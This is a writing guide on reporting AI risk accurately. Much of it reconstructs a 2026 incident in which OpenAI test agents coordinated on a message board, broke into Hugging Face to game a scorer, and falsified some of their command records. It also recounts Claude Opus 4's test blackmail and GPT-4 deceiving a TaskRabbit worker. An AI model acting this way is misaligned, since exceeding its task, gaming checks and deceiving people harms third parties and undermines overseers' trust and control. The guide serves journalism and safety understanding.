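The sentences in the left-hand column below form a complete explanation of exactly 100 words. It contains no analogy and covers all five statements.

| Explanation | Statement it carries |
|---|---|
| Developers do not write an AI system's behaviour as rules. | Developers train these systems |
| They train it, adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well. | Developers train these systems |
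| Tests show how it behaves in situations people try, but cannot yet confirm what it will do elsewhere. | Developers cannot fully check what a system has learned to pursue |
| A system pursuing a task can have reason to avoid shutdown, which would leave the task unfinished. | A capable system can have reasons to avoid correction |
| AI already does some of the research behind better AI, which may leave less time for checking. | AI does a growing share of AI research |
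| One company can pause, but rivals may continue, and companies have no agreed way to check on each other. | Companies and states find it hard to stop |
| Researchers disagree about how serious this is. | None, but readers need to know that the claim is disputed |

The sentence about shutdown is most likely to need more explanation, because readers have to accept that an AI could have a reason to resist shutdown without any feeling behind it. With 50 more words, an explainer could add the coffee robot there and mention that it has no fear of being switched off. The sentence about rivals leaves out states, which would need their own sentence. An explainer with room for only one sentence should keep the one that answers the reader's question.

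## Telling a real incident accurately

Analogies can't provide the evidence that real incidents do. In one of the best-documented cases, from July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI published its account on 26 August in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a shorter blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research had investigated separately, and they published their findings the same day in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

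### What happened

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can hack. Each agent received a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to fetch a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions allowed only that flaw and said that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

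Some of the tasks could not be done. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs are impossible to break into through the intended flaw. 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up in messages between agents. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

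| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using such notes, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI repairs the store, which wipes the messages, and restarts its tests |
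| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

About 1,200 agents used the new message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They used login details that people had left exposed online and previously unknown security flaws. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and data on its site.

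Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the intrusion, and told the police, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave weeks earlier but had not recognised how serious it was. So it is wrong to write either that nobody at OpenAI noticed anything or that OpenAI caught its own agents.

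The attack ended in stages. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process shut the agents down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. OpenAI then stopped the tests, rebuilt the affected systems and shut down the research model. It found one version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

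### What the agents were trying to do

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had a way to work out the flag for any task without doing it. But some had read the public paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to make cheating look like a genuine solution.

Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack grew out of this search, and that its main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. They examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest period. Ninety-seven mentioned the scorer as a reason, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30 percent. An AI system classified the reasons,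 and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

OpenAI instead emphasizes looking up solutions online, which it calls "a primary driver", although it also describes the agents' reasoning about the scorer. A writer without room to explain this disagreement can say that the agents were looking for ways to cheat on a test, which fits both accounts.

The scorer's extra check did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out, and the break-in did not raise their scores. This detail is worth including where there is room, because without it readers may imagine a clever plan that worked.

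Early reports had less information. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing a combination of models, including a more capable pre-release one. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype, but readers could easily have taken "pre-release" to mean the next product. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) ran the subheading "The AI didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". The agents' written reasoning, published four weeks later, contradicts the claim that the AI didn't know. Many agents had noted that Hugging Face was outside their task. One added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

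### What the case supports

The case is good evidence that AI agents will sometimes pursue a score in ways nobody intended, even when their instructions forbid those methods. It also shows that others can notice the harm before a leading developer does. It does not support three other claims that people often attach to it.

The agents did not show a wish to survive. Some of them deliberately risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer, usually after concluding that they could no longer pass. In one exchange, an agent asked another to accept the loss of its run, and the other agreed. Their messages included words such as "sacrifice" and "permadeath", which sound like fear of death when quoted alone. Nobody tested how these agents would have reacted to a person switching them off.

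The agents built tools and passed on notes, so later agents could do more than earlier ones. But none of them trained a better model, so they did not improve themselves.

A fair summary is that people stopped the agents, but late and after more than one attempt. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen logins, some agents posted that their access no longer worked, and others waited for it to return. But the first repair failed, and the agents had a new message board about a day after OpenAI restarted its tests.

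The claim that the agents covered their tracks needs more care. Wijk and colleagues found that 96 agents, about 7 percent of those whose records they examined, had falsified the record of a command they ran. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be hiding anything from people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This seems to conflict with the altered records that the investigators received, unless OpenAI and the investigators are describing different logs. A writer can safely say that some agents falsified small parts of their records while looking for ways to trick the scorer.

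### Careless security or uncontrollable AI?

Some people think the incident shows careless security more than uncontrollable AI, and a lot of evidence supports them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs, including the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI was not running its monitors of the agents' reasoning during these tests. In a later experiment, a model was over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task when it had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are old ones, namely to isolate anything that runs code and to watch who is using which login. On this view, only the attacker's speed and independence were new.

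Careless security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them then attacked another company when nobody had told them to. OpenAI traces this partly to training. In one training run, agents increasingly probed systems they were not meant to touch, and some were rewarded for it. One agent copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate and received full credit. Better security would contain this problem but not fix it, because the difficulty is in steering what the agents do.

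Similar incidents at other companies also make it harder to blame this one on a single company's mistakes. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 incidents of misbehaviour by large developers' agents. These range from faking results to escaping a test environment, so the total doesn't show how serious the problem is.

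At the other extreme, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last one we get. The incident supports calling it a warning, but six days of reading transcripts could not establish whether it will be the last, because that depends on future systems.

Knowing whether good security would have been enough would settle the argument, but the evidence is weakest on that point. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had studied the attack by then, and outsiders have not checked the claim. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to assess its safeguards. Until someone assesses them, a writer can say that poor security let the agents out, and that training had made them likely to take advantage of it.

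### The story in 30, 100 and 250 words

At 30 words, there is room for whose agents they were, what they did, why, and how it ended:

> In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, while trying to pass a test. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and locked them out.

This version keeps the test and the break-in in one sentence. Two other versions of about this length are worse. "Hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI, hacked a company and covered their tracks" omits the test and describes small trials as a cover-up. "Escaped" also suggests that the agents moved elsewhere, but they were running on OpenAI's computers and sending commands from there. "During a routine test, a software flaw gave some OpenAI agents access to another company's data" is too reassuring because it omits that the agents looked for the flaw and used it.

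At 100 words, the story should include the conditions that made the attack more likely and OpenAI's missed warnings:

> In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and some tasks were impossible. About 700 agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to look for ways to cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to, and many had noted that it was outside their task. Hugging Face detected the break-in and locked them out. OpenAI had missed earlier warnings and only later discovered that its own agents were responsible. It then shut down the tests.

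A reader of this version has what they need to blame the company, the agents or both. At 250 words, there is also room for the disagreement about motive, the agents that refused, and the limits of the evidence:

> In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Each had to break into a target program through one particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were meant to work separately and offline, but they found flaws in OpenAI's systems, and about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents began exchanging messages, mostly about ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them broke into another company, Hugging Face. Outside investigators concluded that most were trying to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that they were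 looking for answers. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and many noted that it was outside their task. A few refused to take part, but none alerted a person. Hugging Face detected the break-in, locked the agents out and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI, which had missed warning signs since May, discovered on 20 July that its agents were involved and shut down the tests. The break-in did not raise the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to fool. OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' reasoning, and says its current monitors would have raised the alarm a day before the break-in. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not assess its safeguards, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

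### A published retelling

An article about AI governance in the National Law Review tells the story in two short paragraphs. Much of it is right, but two of its statements go wrong in ways that are easy to copy:

| The article's version | What the August reports found |
|---|---|
| More than 1,200 agents broke out, coordinated and attacked outside systems | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face |
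| Their goal was to pass a test they thought they would otherwise fail | This is a fair summary of both accounts of the motive |
| No agent alerted a researcher | Correct, as far as the investigators could tell. Between three and six agents considered reporting what they saw, and none did |
| The developer did not detect the activity until one of the targets began tracking the attack | True of the attack itself, but OpenAI had seen the first message board in May and June |
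| The agents knew they should not cheat and cheated anyway | Broadly right, though some agents refused to join |

More seriously, the article doesn't mention that OpenAI had switched off safeguards or that some tasks were impossible, so readers will assume that the agents behaved this way under normal conditions. It also doesn't name OpenAI or Hugging Face, which makes the story hard to check.

The text around the incident can also affect what readers believe about it. The article describes the paperclip maximiser as resisting every effort to shut it down, then introduces the incident by saying that recent events make such a machine harder to dismiss. After the incident, it moves directly to recursive self-improvement. The comparison is partly fair, because the agents did pursue a narrow goal to an absurd length. But a reader could easily conclude that they also resisted shutdown and were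 improving themselves, which the article never says.

### Does the story persuade people?

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women who heard messages about AI risk. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

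In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risk, which had sounded like speculation in the first round, now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

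This fits the earlier evidence that people distrust AI companies, but it is weak evidence of how much difference a real event makes. Engagious published no figures and did not say how many people took part. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the break-in. It replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. The new script also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive.

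Engagious was also looking for a message that would win support for regulation, so it measured persuasion rather than understanding. Its summary says that an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, hacked others and engaged in deception, but doesn't say whom it deceived. Both August sessions came before the main reports, so the participants can't have heard what METR and Redwood found. Someone who left a session convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe may have learned very little about the incident itself. They may not have needed that conviction to support regulation, either, because in the first round people backed the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

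### Four stories that went wrong

In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. The training rewarded good deals but not good English, and the bots drifted into repetitive strings such as "to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the set-up to keep them speaking English. News outlets wrongly suggested that Facebook had panicked and shut down an AI after it invented its own language.

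In June 2023, news outlets reported that an AI-controlled US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation because the operator kept stopping it from destroying its targets. The story came from a conference talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the Air Force. He then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Asking when and where the simulation took place would have exposed the mistake.

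Earlier that year, OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4 lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. GPT-4 needed the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, and it claimed to have a vision impairment after reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot. A researcher was operating the website for GPT-4 and had helped it along the way, but many retellings described it going online and hiring a human by itself. The same round of tests found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without help, a finding that got much less attention.

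In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in a test, had threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The company, the engineer and the emails were all invented, but some people who read about the test thought a real engineer had been blackmailed. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could either blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement, and in one version it chose blackmail 84 percent of the time. When the model had other options, it tended to prefer milder ones, such as pleading with managers by email. The result shows what the model could do under that pressure, but the 84 percent doesn't apply to ordinary use.

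### Questions to ask of any incident

A few questions would have caught all of these mistakes. The break-in at Hugging Face shows what a good answer looks like:

| Question | Hugging Face, July 2026 | An earlier story that needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Did it happen, or did someone imagine it? | It happened, and the victim reported it independently | The Air Force drone |
| Was it a test, and who set it up? | OpenAI set the test and switched off safeguards, but the company attacked was real | Claude Opus 4 |
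| What had people told the system, and what did they do for it? | They told it to use one particular flaw, and nobody helped with the attack | GPT-4 and TaskRabbit |
| How often did it happen? | About 700 of tens of thousands of agents took part | Claude Opus 4 |
| How did it end? | Hugging Face locked the agents out, and OpenAI later shut them down | Facebook's chatbots |
| Who is the source, and has anyone checked? | Both companies published accounts, and outsiders read about 1,300 agents' records | The Air Force drone |

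The question of how common a behaviour was often has several correct answers, depending on which agents are counted. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched. If it was 20,000, 3.5 percent took part in the attack. Of the 1,200 that used the message board at any time, about 58 percent did. Of the 533 that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began, over 90 percent did. The first figure alone makes the behaviour sound rare, and the last makes it sound almost universal. Together the figures are more informative, because they suggest that an agent's chance of joining depended heavily on whether it had found the others.

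How outsiders checked what happened also matters. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They could not run the main model involved. Three people could not read all the text, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though agents running on Sol had joined the attack. They warn that Sol made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could have misled them.

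Sometimes nobody can answer these questions yet. On 16 July, an accurate article could have said that an AI agent system had broken into Hugging Face, but that nobody knew whose it was, what it was looking for, whether a criminal had sent it or whether it was part of a test.

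## Finding the oversimplifications in a draft

A writer can get every fact of the Hugging Face story right and still mislead readers with one verb. Writers miss faults like this in their own drafts because they know the subject and fill in what a sentence leaves out. It helps to read the draft four times, first for words that imply a mind, then for too much certainty, then for claims of proof, and finally for mixed tenses and missing steps.

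### Words that imply a mind

On the first pass, a writer can mark every verb that normally has a person as its subject, such as "wants", "lies" or "knows". The writer can then replace each one with a description of what somebody watching the system would have seen.

| Draft | Revision |
|---|---|
| The AI lied about running the tests. | The AI reported that it had run the tests, but its log shows that it hadn't. |
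| The AI hallucinated a court case. | The AI cited a court case that doesn't exist. |
| The AI didn't want to die. | In an experiment, the AI disabled the command that would have switched it off and carried on with its task. |

To lie, someone has to know the truth and mean to deceive. The log shows that the report was false, but not whether the system knew the truth or meant to deceive. "Hallucinated" has a similar problem, because it suggests that the system perceives things.

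The computer scientist Murray Shanahan made the best-known case against such words in *Talking About Large Language Models*. A model asked who first walked on the Moon will answer "Neil Armstrong", but Shanahan says we have really asked it which words are likely to come next, given all the text that people have written. A person who knows the answer can also check it against the world and change their mind. Shanahan accepts casual talk, such as saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, because it misleads nobody. But language models converse so well that readers may take the same kind of remark about them literally.

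In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues make a similar complaint about researchers. In the 1970s, several teams taught apes sign language and reported astonishing conversations. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and admirers thought she had invented a name for it, though she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could form sentences, watched the recordings and found that Nim was often copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in researchers studying AI "scheming", who rely on striking anecdotes, run too few control conditions, and choose words that assume what the experiment should establish. They conclude that the research needs better experiments, not that it is pointless.

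The case for keeping some of this language goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who plays against a chess program and thinks "it is trying to protect its queen" will predict its moves far better than someone who tries to follow its arithmetic. Similarly, "the system pursues a goal" helps readers predict that if they block one route, the system will probably take another to the same result. Without the word "goal", the sentence would be something like "the system's outputs vary with circumstances in ways that keep raising the same quantity", which is longer and which few readers would understand.

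Removing too much anthropomorphic language can also make a description false. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) counts a description as non-anthropomorphic only if it avoids human verbs and presents the AI as a tool that people use. By that standard, "AI agents broke into Hugging Face" should become something like "OpenAI used AI agents to access Hugging Face's systems". That sentence is false, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do it. When no person chose the action, the system has to be the subject of the sentence.

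A reasonable rule is to allow "pursues a goal" where it fits the system's behaviour, say once that the phrase doesn't imply feelings, and cut "wants", "hates" and "lies".

### Whether the wording changes minds

Hou and colleagues tested whether anthropomorphic language changes what the public thinks about AI, as its critics often assume. They recruited 815 Americans with no background in computer science, 718 of whom read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Half the texts used anthropomorphic language, and the other half presented the same content without it. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", which the other replaced with "the mechanisms behind them". Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading.

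The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures of opinion, including the one on losing control of AI, and was inconclusive on the other. The evidence was weaker for language models alone. It favoured no effect on seven measures, weakly favoured an effect on one (whether AI will match human teachers), and was inconclusive on the rest, including loss of control. So the finding of no effect on opinions about loss of control depends a good deal on people who had read about recommendation systems.

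The other 97 participants read excerpts from three published articles that warned of AI's dangers. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence on whether their beliefs about losing control had changed was inconclusive, although much of the text was about that. Hou and colleagues measure evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about society were roughly 147,000 times as likely if reading had changed people's opinions as if it hadn't. For safety testing the factor was about 37, but the questions asked before and after reading were different, which may explain some of the drop.

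This is good evidence that a single "thinks" left in a draft doesn't sway the public. As Hou and colleagues point out, it doesn't cover years of exposure. They also didn't test the words that stories about misbehaviour rely on most, such as "lied" or "schemed". And a reader's opinion of AI can stay the same while their idea of how it works becomes less accurate. The reason to fix the verbs is accuracy, and a writer short of time should check the substance first.

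### Too much certainty

On the second pass, underline "will", "inevitably" and "never", along with "only" and "just", which claim certainty more quietly. A draft might say:

> Once AI can do its own research, it will rapidly become superintelligent and we will lose control.

Each "will" hides a condition. Progress accelerates only if discoveries don't get harder too quickly, and people lose control only if they fail to use the time they have. A revision that keeps the conditions would be:

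> If AI starts doing its own research, progress could speed up sharply, and people might have too little time to check each new model.

A draft can still oversimplify after every "will" has been changed to "could", because "could" covers almost any probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe, which range from less than 0.01 percent (LeCun) to 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). The sentence "AI could destroy humanity" is consistent with both estimates. Each "could" needs a condition, a reason, or a number with the name of the person who gave it.

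Near-agreement that something is possible can also hide disagreement about whether it is likely. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that all but two of 25 experts said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Semafor's source is probably *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which also draws on 25 interviews but describes researchers as "divided" on the risks, the timing and even the possibility.

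### Numbers for the end of the world

A probability can mislead readers if the writer leaves out which outcome it refers to or by when, even though it looks more precise than "could". In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, several of his peers gave estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". The article's opening summary changes this to "this decade", which shortens ten years to about four. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s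 human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose statement is about loss of control rather than extinction.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports similar-sounding figures for much smaller disasters. Its panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe. Their definition of a catastrophe includes losses of more than 100 billion dollars, which a bad hurricane can cause.

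| Who | Chance | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years |
| Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Williams | 70% | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Within three years |
| Christiano | A "meaningful risk" | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" |
| Panel of 272 | More than 10% for each of 18 risks | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 |

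Each row is an answer to a different question, so an article that lists them together as "experts' odds of doom" is comparing different things.

These people also chose to speak. Irving's estimate comes from a series of interviews with laboratory staff. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the makers of the series admit the sample isn't representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much self-selection can matter. People who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard gave an average chance of 50.5 percent before it began, about three times the average among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

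### What AI researchers said when asked

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest repeated survey of AI researchers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the newest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the chance that future AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit.

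| | 2023 survey | December 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median is the middle answer, while the mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so a few very high answers pull it up. If five researchers answered 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65 percent, the median would be 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, the same as the 2023 figures. Journalists sometimes confuse the two. IFLScience called the 2023 median of 5 percent the mean, which made the researchers' average answer seem about a third of what it was.

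The statement "Researchers' fear of extinction doubles" would be true of the median but badly misleading, because the mean hardly changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a small share of them change their minds. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that in 2023, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question. In the new survey, the figure was 51 percent.

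The spread of answers is more informative than either average. Across three versions of the question, about half the researchers gave less than 10 percent, a quarter gave between 10 and 25 percent, and a quarter gave 25 percent or more. An article that quotes Yampolskiy against LeCun exaggerates the disagreement, since most researchers are nowhere near either of them. An article that says "experts put the risk at 10 percent" hides it. A fair sentence would be:

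> In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, about half said there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

Only about 10 percent of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited replied, and 1,580 replies remained after it removed people invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers also predate what AI agents did in 2026.

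The wording of a survey question about future AI can change the answers a great deal, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of such surveys. When AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave it an even chance of happening by 2042. When it asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2098. A writer can therefore alarm or calm readers by choosing which date to quote.

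The same choice exists with the risk itself. Portfolio mentions a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. That doesn't contradict the 51 percent, because someone can put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent and still worry more about deepfakes. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, nearly twice the share who said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Believing the risk is serious doesn't mean wanting development to slow down, either. When asked what pace would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster, 34 percent slower and 29 percent the current pace.

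### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

These qualifications may make readers trust a writer less, but *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, found that stating a figure's uncertainty only slightly reduced trust in the figure and its source. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, 5,780 people read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, either alone or with a statement of its uncertainty. Readers noticed the uncertainty when it was stated, and most of the fall in trust came when it was put in words, such as a remark that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower, rather than as a numerical range.

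The advice for a measured quantity is therefore to give the range. Writing "METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it" should lose little trust and is more honest than writing "twice as fast".

The result may not carry over to forecasts, because van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about present facts. Nobody has measured the risk of extinction, so there is no margin of error to report, and writers shouldn't present the spread in researchers' estimates as one. They can only say what each researcher thinks and how much the researchers disagree.

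### Claims of proof

The third pass is a search for the terms "proved", "mathematically impossible", "guaranteed" and "provably safe". One common claim is that mathematicians have proved that superintelligent AI cannot be controlled. This claim rests on real theorems about computer programs, but those theorems rule out less than people think.

The oldest of them comes from Turing in 1936 and concerns the halting problem. Suppose a perfect checker could tell, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever, and if the checker predicts that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

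In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result from whether a program stops to any question about what a program does, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No checker can answer such a question correctly for every program.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). Suppose we had a perfect harm checker. For any program P, we could build a new program that runs P, sealed off so that it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful if P stops. The new program is harmful exactly when P stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether P stops, whatever program P is. Turing showed that no general method can do this, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

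The reasoning is correct, but it applies to a checker that works for every program, which engineers rarely need. A program that only prints "hello" will obviously stop. Programmers can also use restricted languages in which every loop has a fixed number of repetitions, so every program stops. A checker also doesn't have to settle hard cases. It can accept only the programs it can show to be safe and reject the rest, including some harmless ones, without letting a harmful one through.

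People have used mathematical proof to check particular programs. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that the core of an operating system called seL4, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some safety properties of small neural networks designed to keep drones from colliding. Each network had 300 units, and today's language models are many millions of times larger.

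The theorems apply equally to the software in spreadsheets and washing machines. No general checker exists for ordinary software, yet people control most of it well enough, so the theorems can't be the reason why AI is especially hard to control.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a superintelligence could write and run other programs, so checking it might mean checking every program it could write. That is a fair point about an AI system with unlimited freedom to run code. It is also a reason to restrict what the system may run, though this would make it less useful.

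Yampolskiy, whose 99.9 percent is the highest of the published estimates, makes a broader case in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He gathers impossibility results from many fields, including Rice's theorem, and adds his own paradox, in which a fully obedient AI is ordered to "Disobey!" and violates the order whatever it does. This shows that no system can carry out every conceivable order, but soldiers and dogs can't either, and nobody needs that kind of control. Yampolskiy has a stronger argument when he complains that nobody has shown advanced AI to be controllable. That reasonably puts the burden of proof on the developers, but it doesn't prove that they will fail.

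The practical obstacle to checking a large language model has little to do with Turing. A model that reads no more than 100 pieces of text, from a vocabulary of 50,000, can receive about 10^470 different prompts. In principle somebody could try them all. In practice the universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Nobody can write a precise definition of "harm" for a checker to use, either. A revised sentence keeps the theorem and adds the real difficulty:

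> Mathematicians have proved that no single method can check every possible program for harm. A method could still work for a particular AI system, but nobody has a method that works for today's large models.

Companies that call a product "provably safe" should also be asked exactly what was proved. The proof for seL4 assumes that the hardware works, and a proof about an AI system would cover only the kinds of harm that people had managed to define.

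### Mixed tenses and missing steps

For the last pass, write "happened", "test" or "future" beside each sentence, and check that the sentence makes this clear to someone who reads nothing else. Here is a draft that fails:

> AI has learned to rewrite its own brain, and each version is smarter than the last.

It could describe an experiment that The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers with unusual care. Researchers at six American universities gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, some graded maths problems and a place to run code. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits to itself and withdrew the other five. The best edit raised its score on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Three smaller models made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so no version built on the one before,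 and the second half of the draft is simply wrong. A version that passes would be:

> In an experiment that nobody has yet repeated, an AI model edited some of its own weights at researchers' request and got slightly better at maths.

Present-tense headlines are an old problem. MIT Technology Review's *AI is learning how to create itself* (2021) opens with a stick figure learning to shuffle across a screen. The software set the figure's obstacle courses and judged its progress without human help, which was a real advance. The article says that machines as smart as people were still a long way off, but a reader who saw only its headline and a similar one from 2026 couldn't tell how much had changed.

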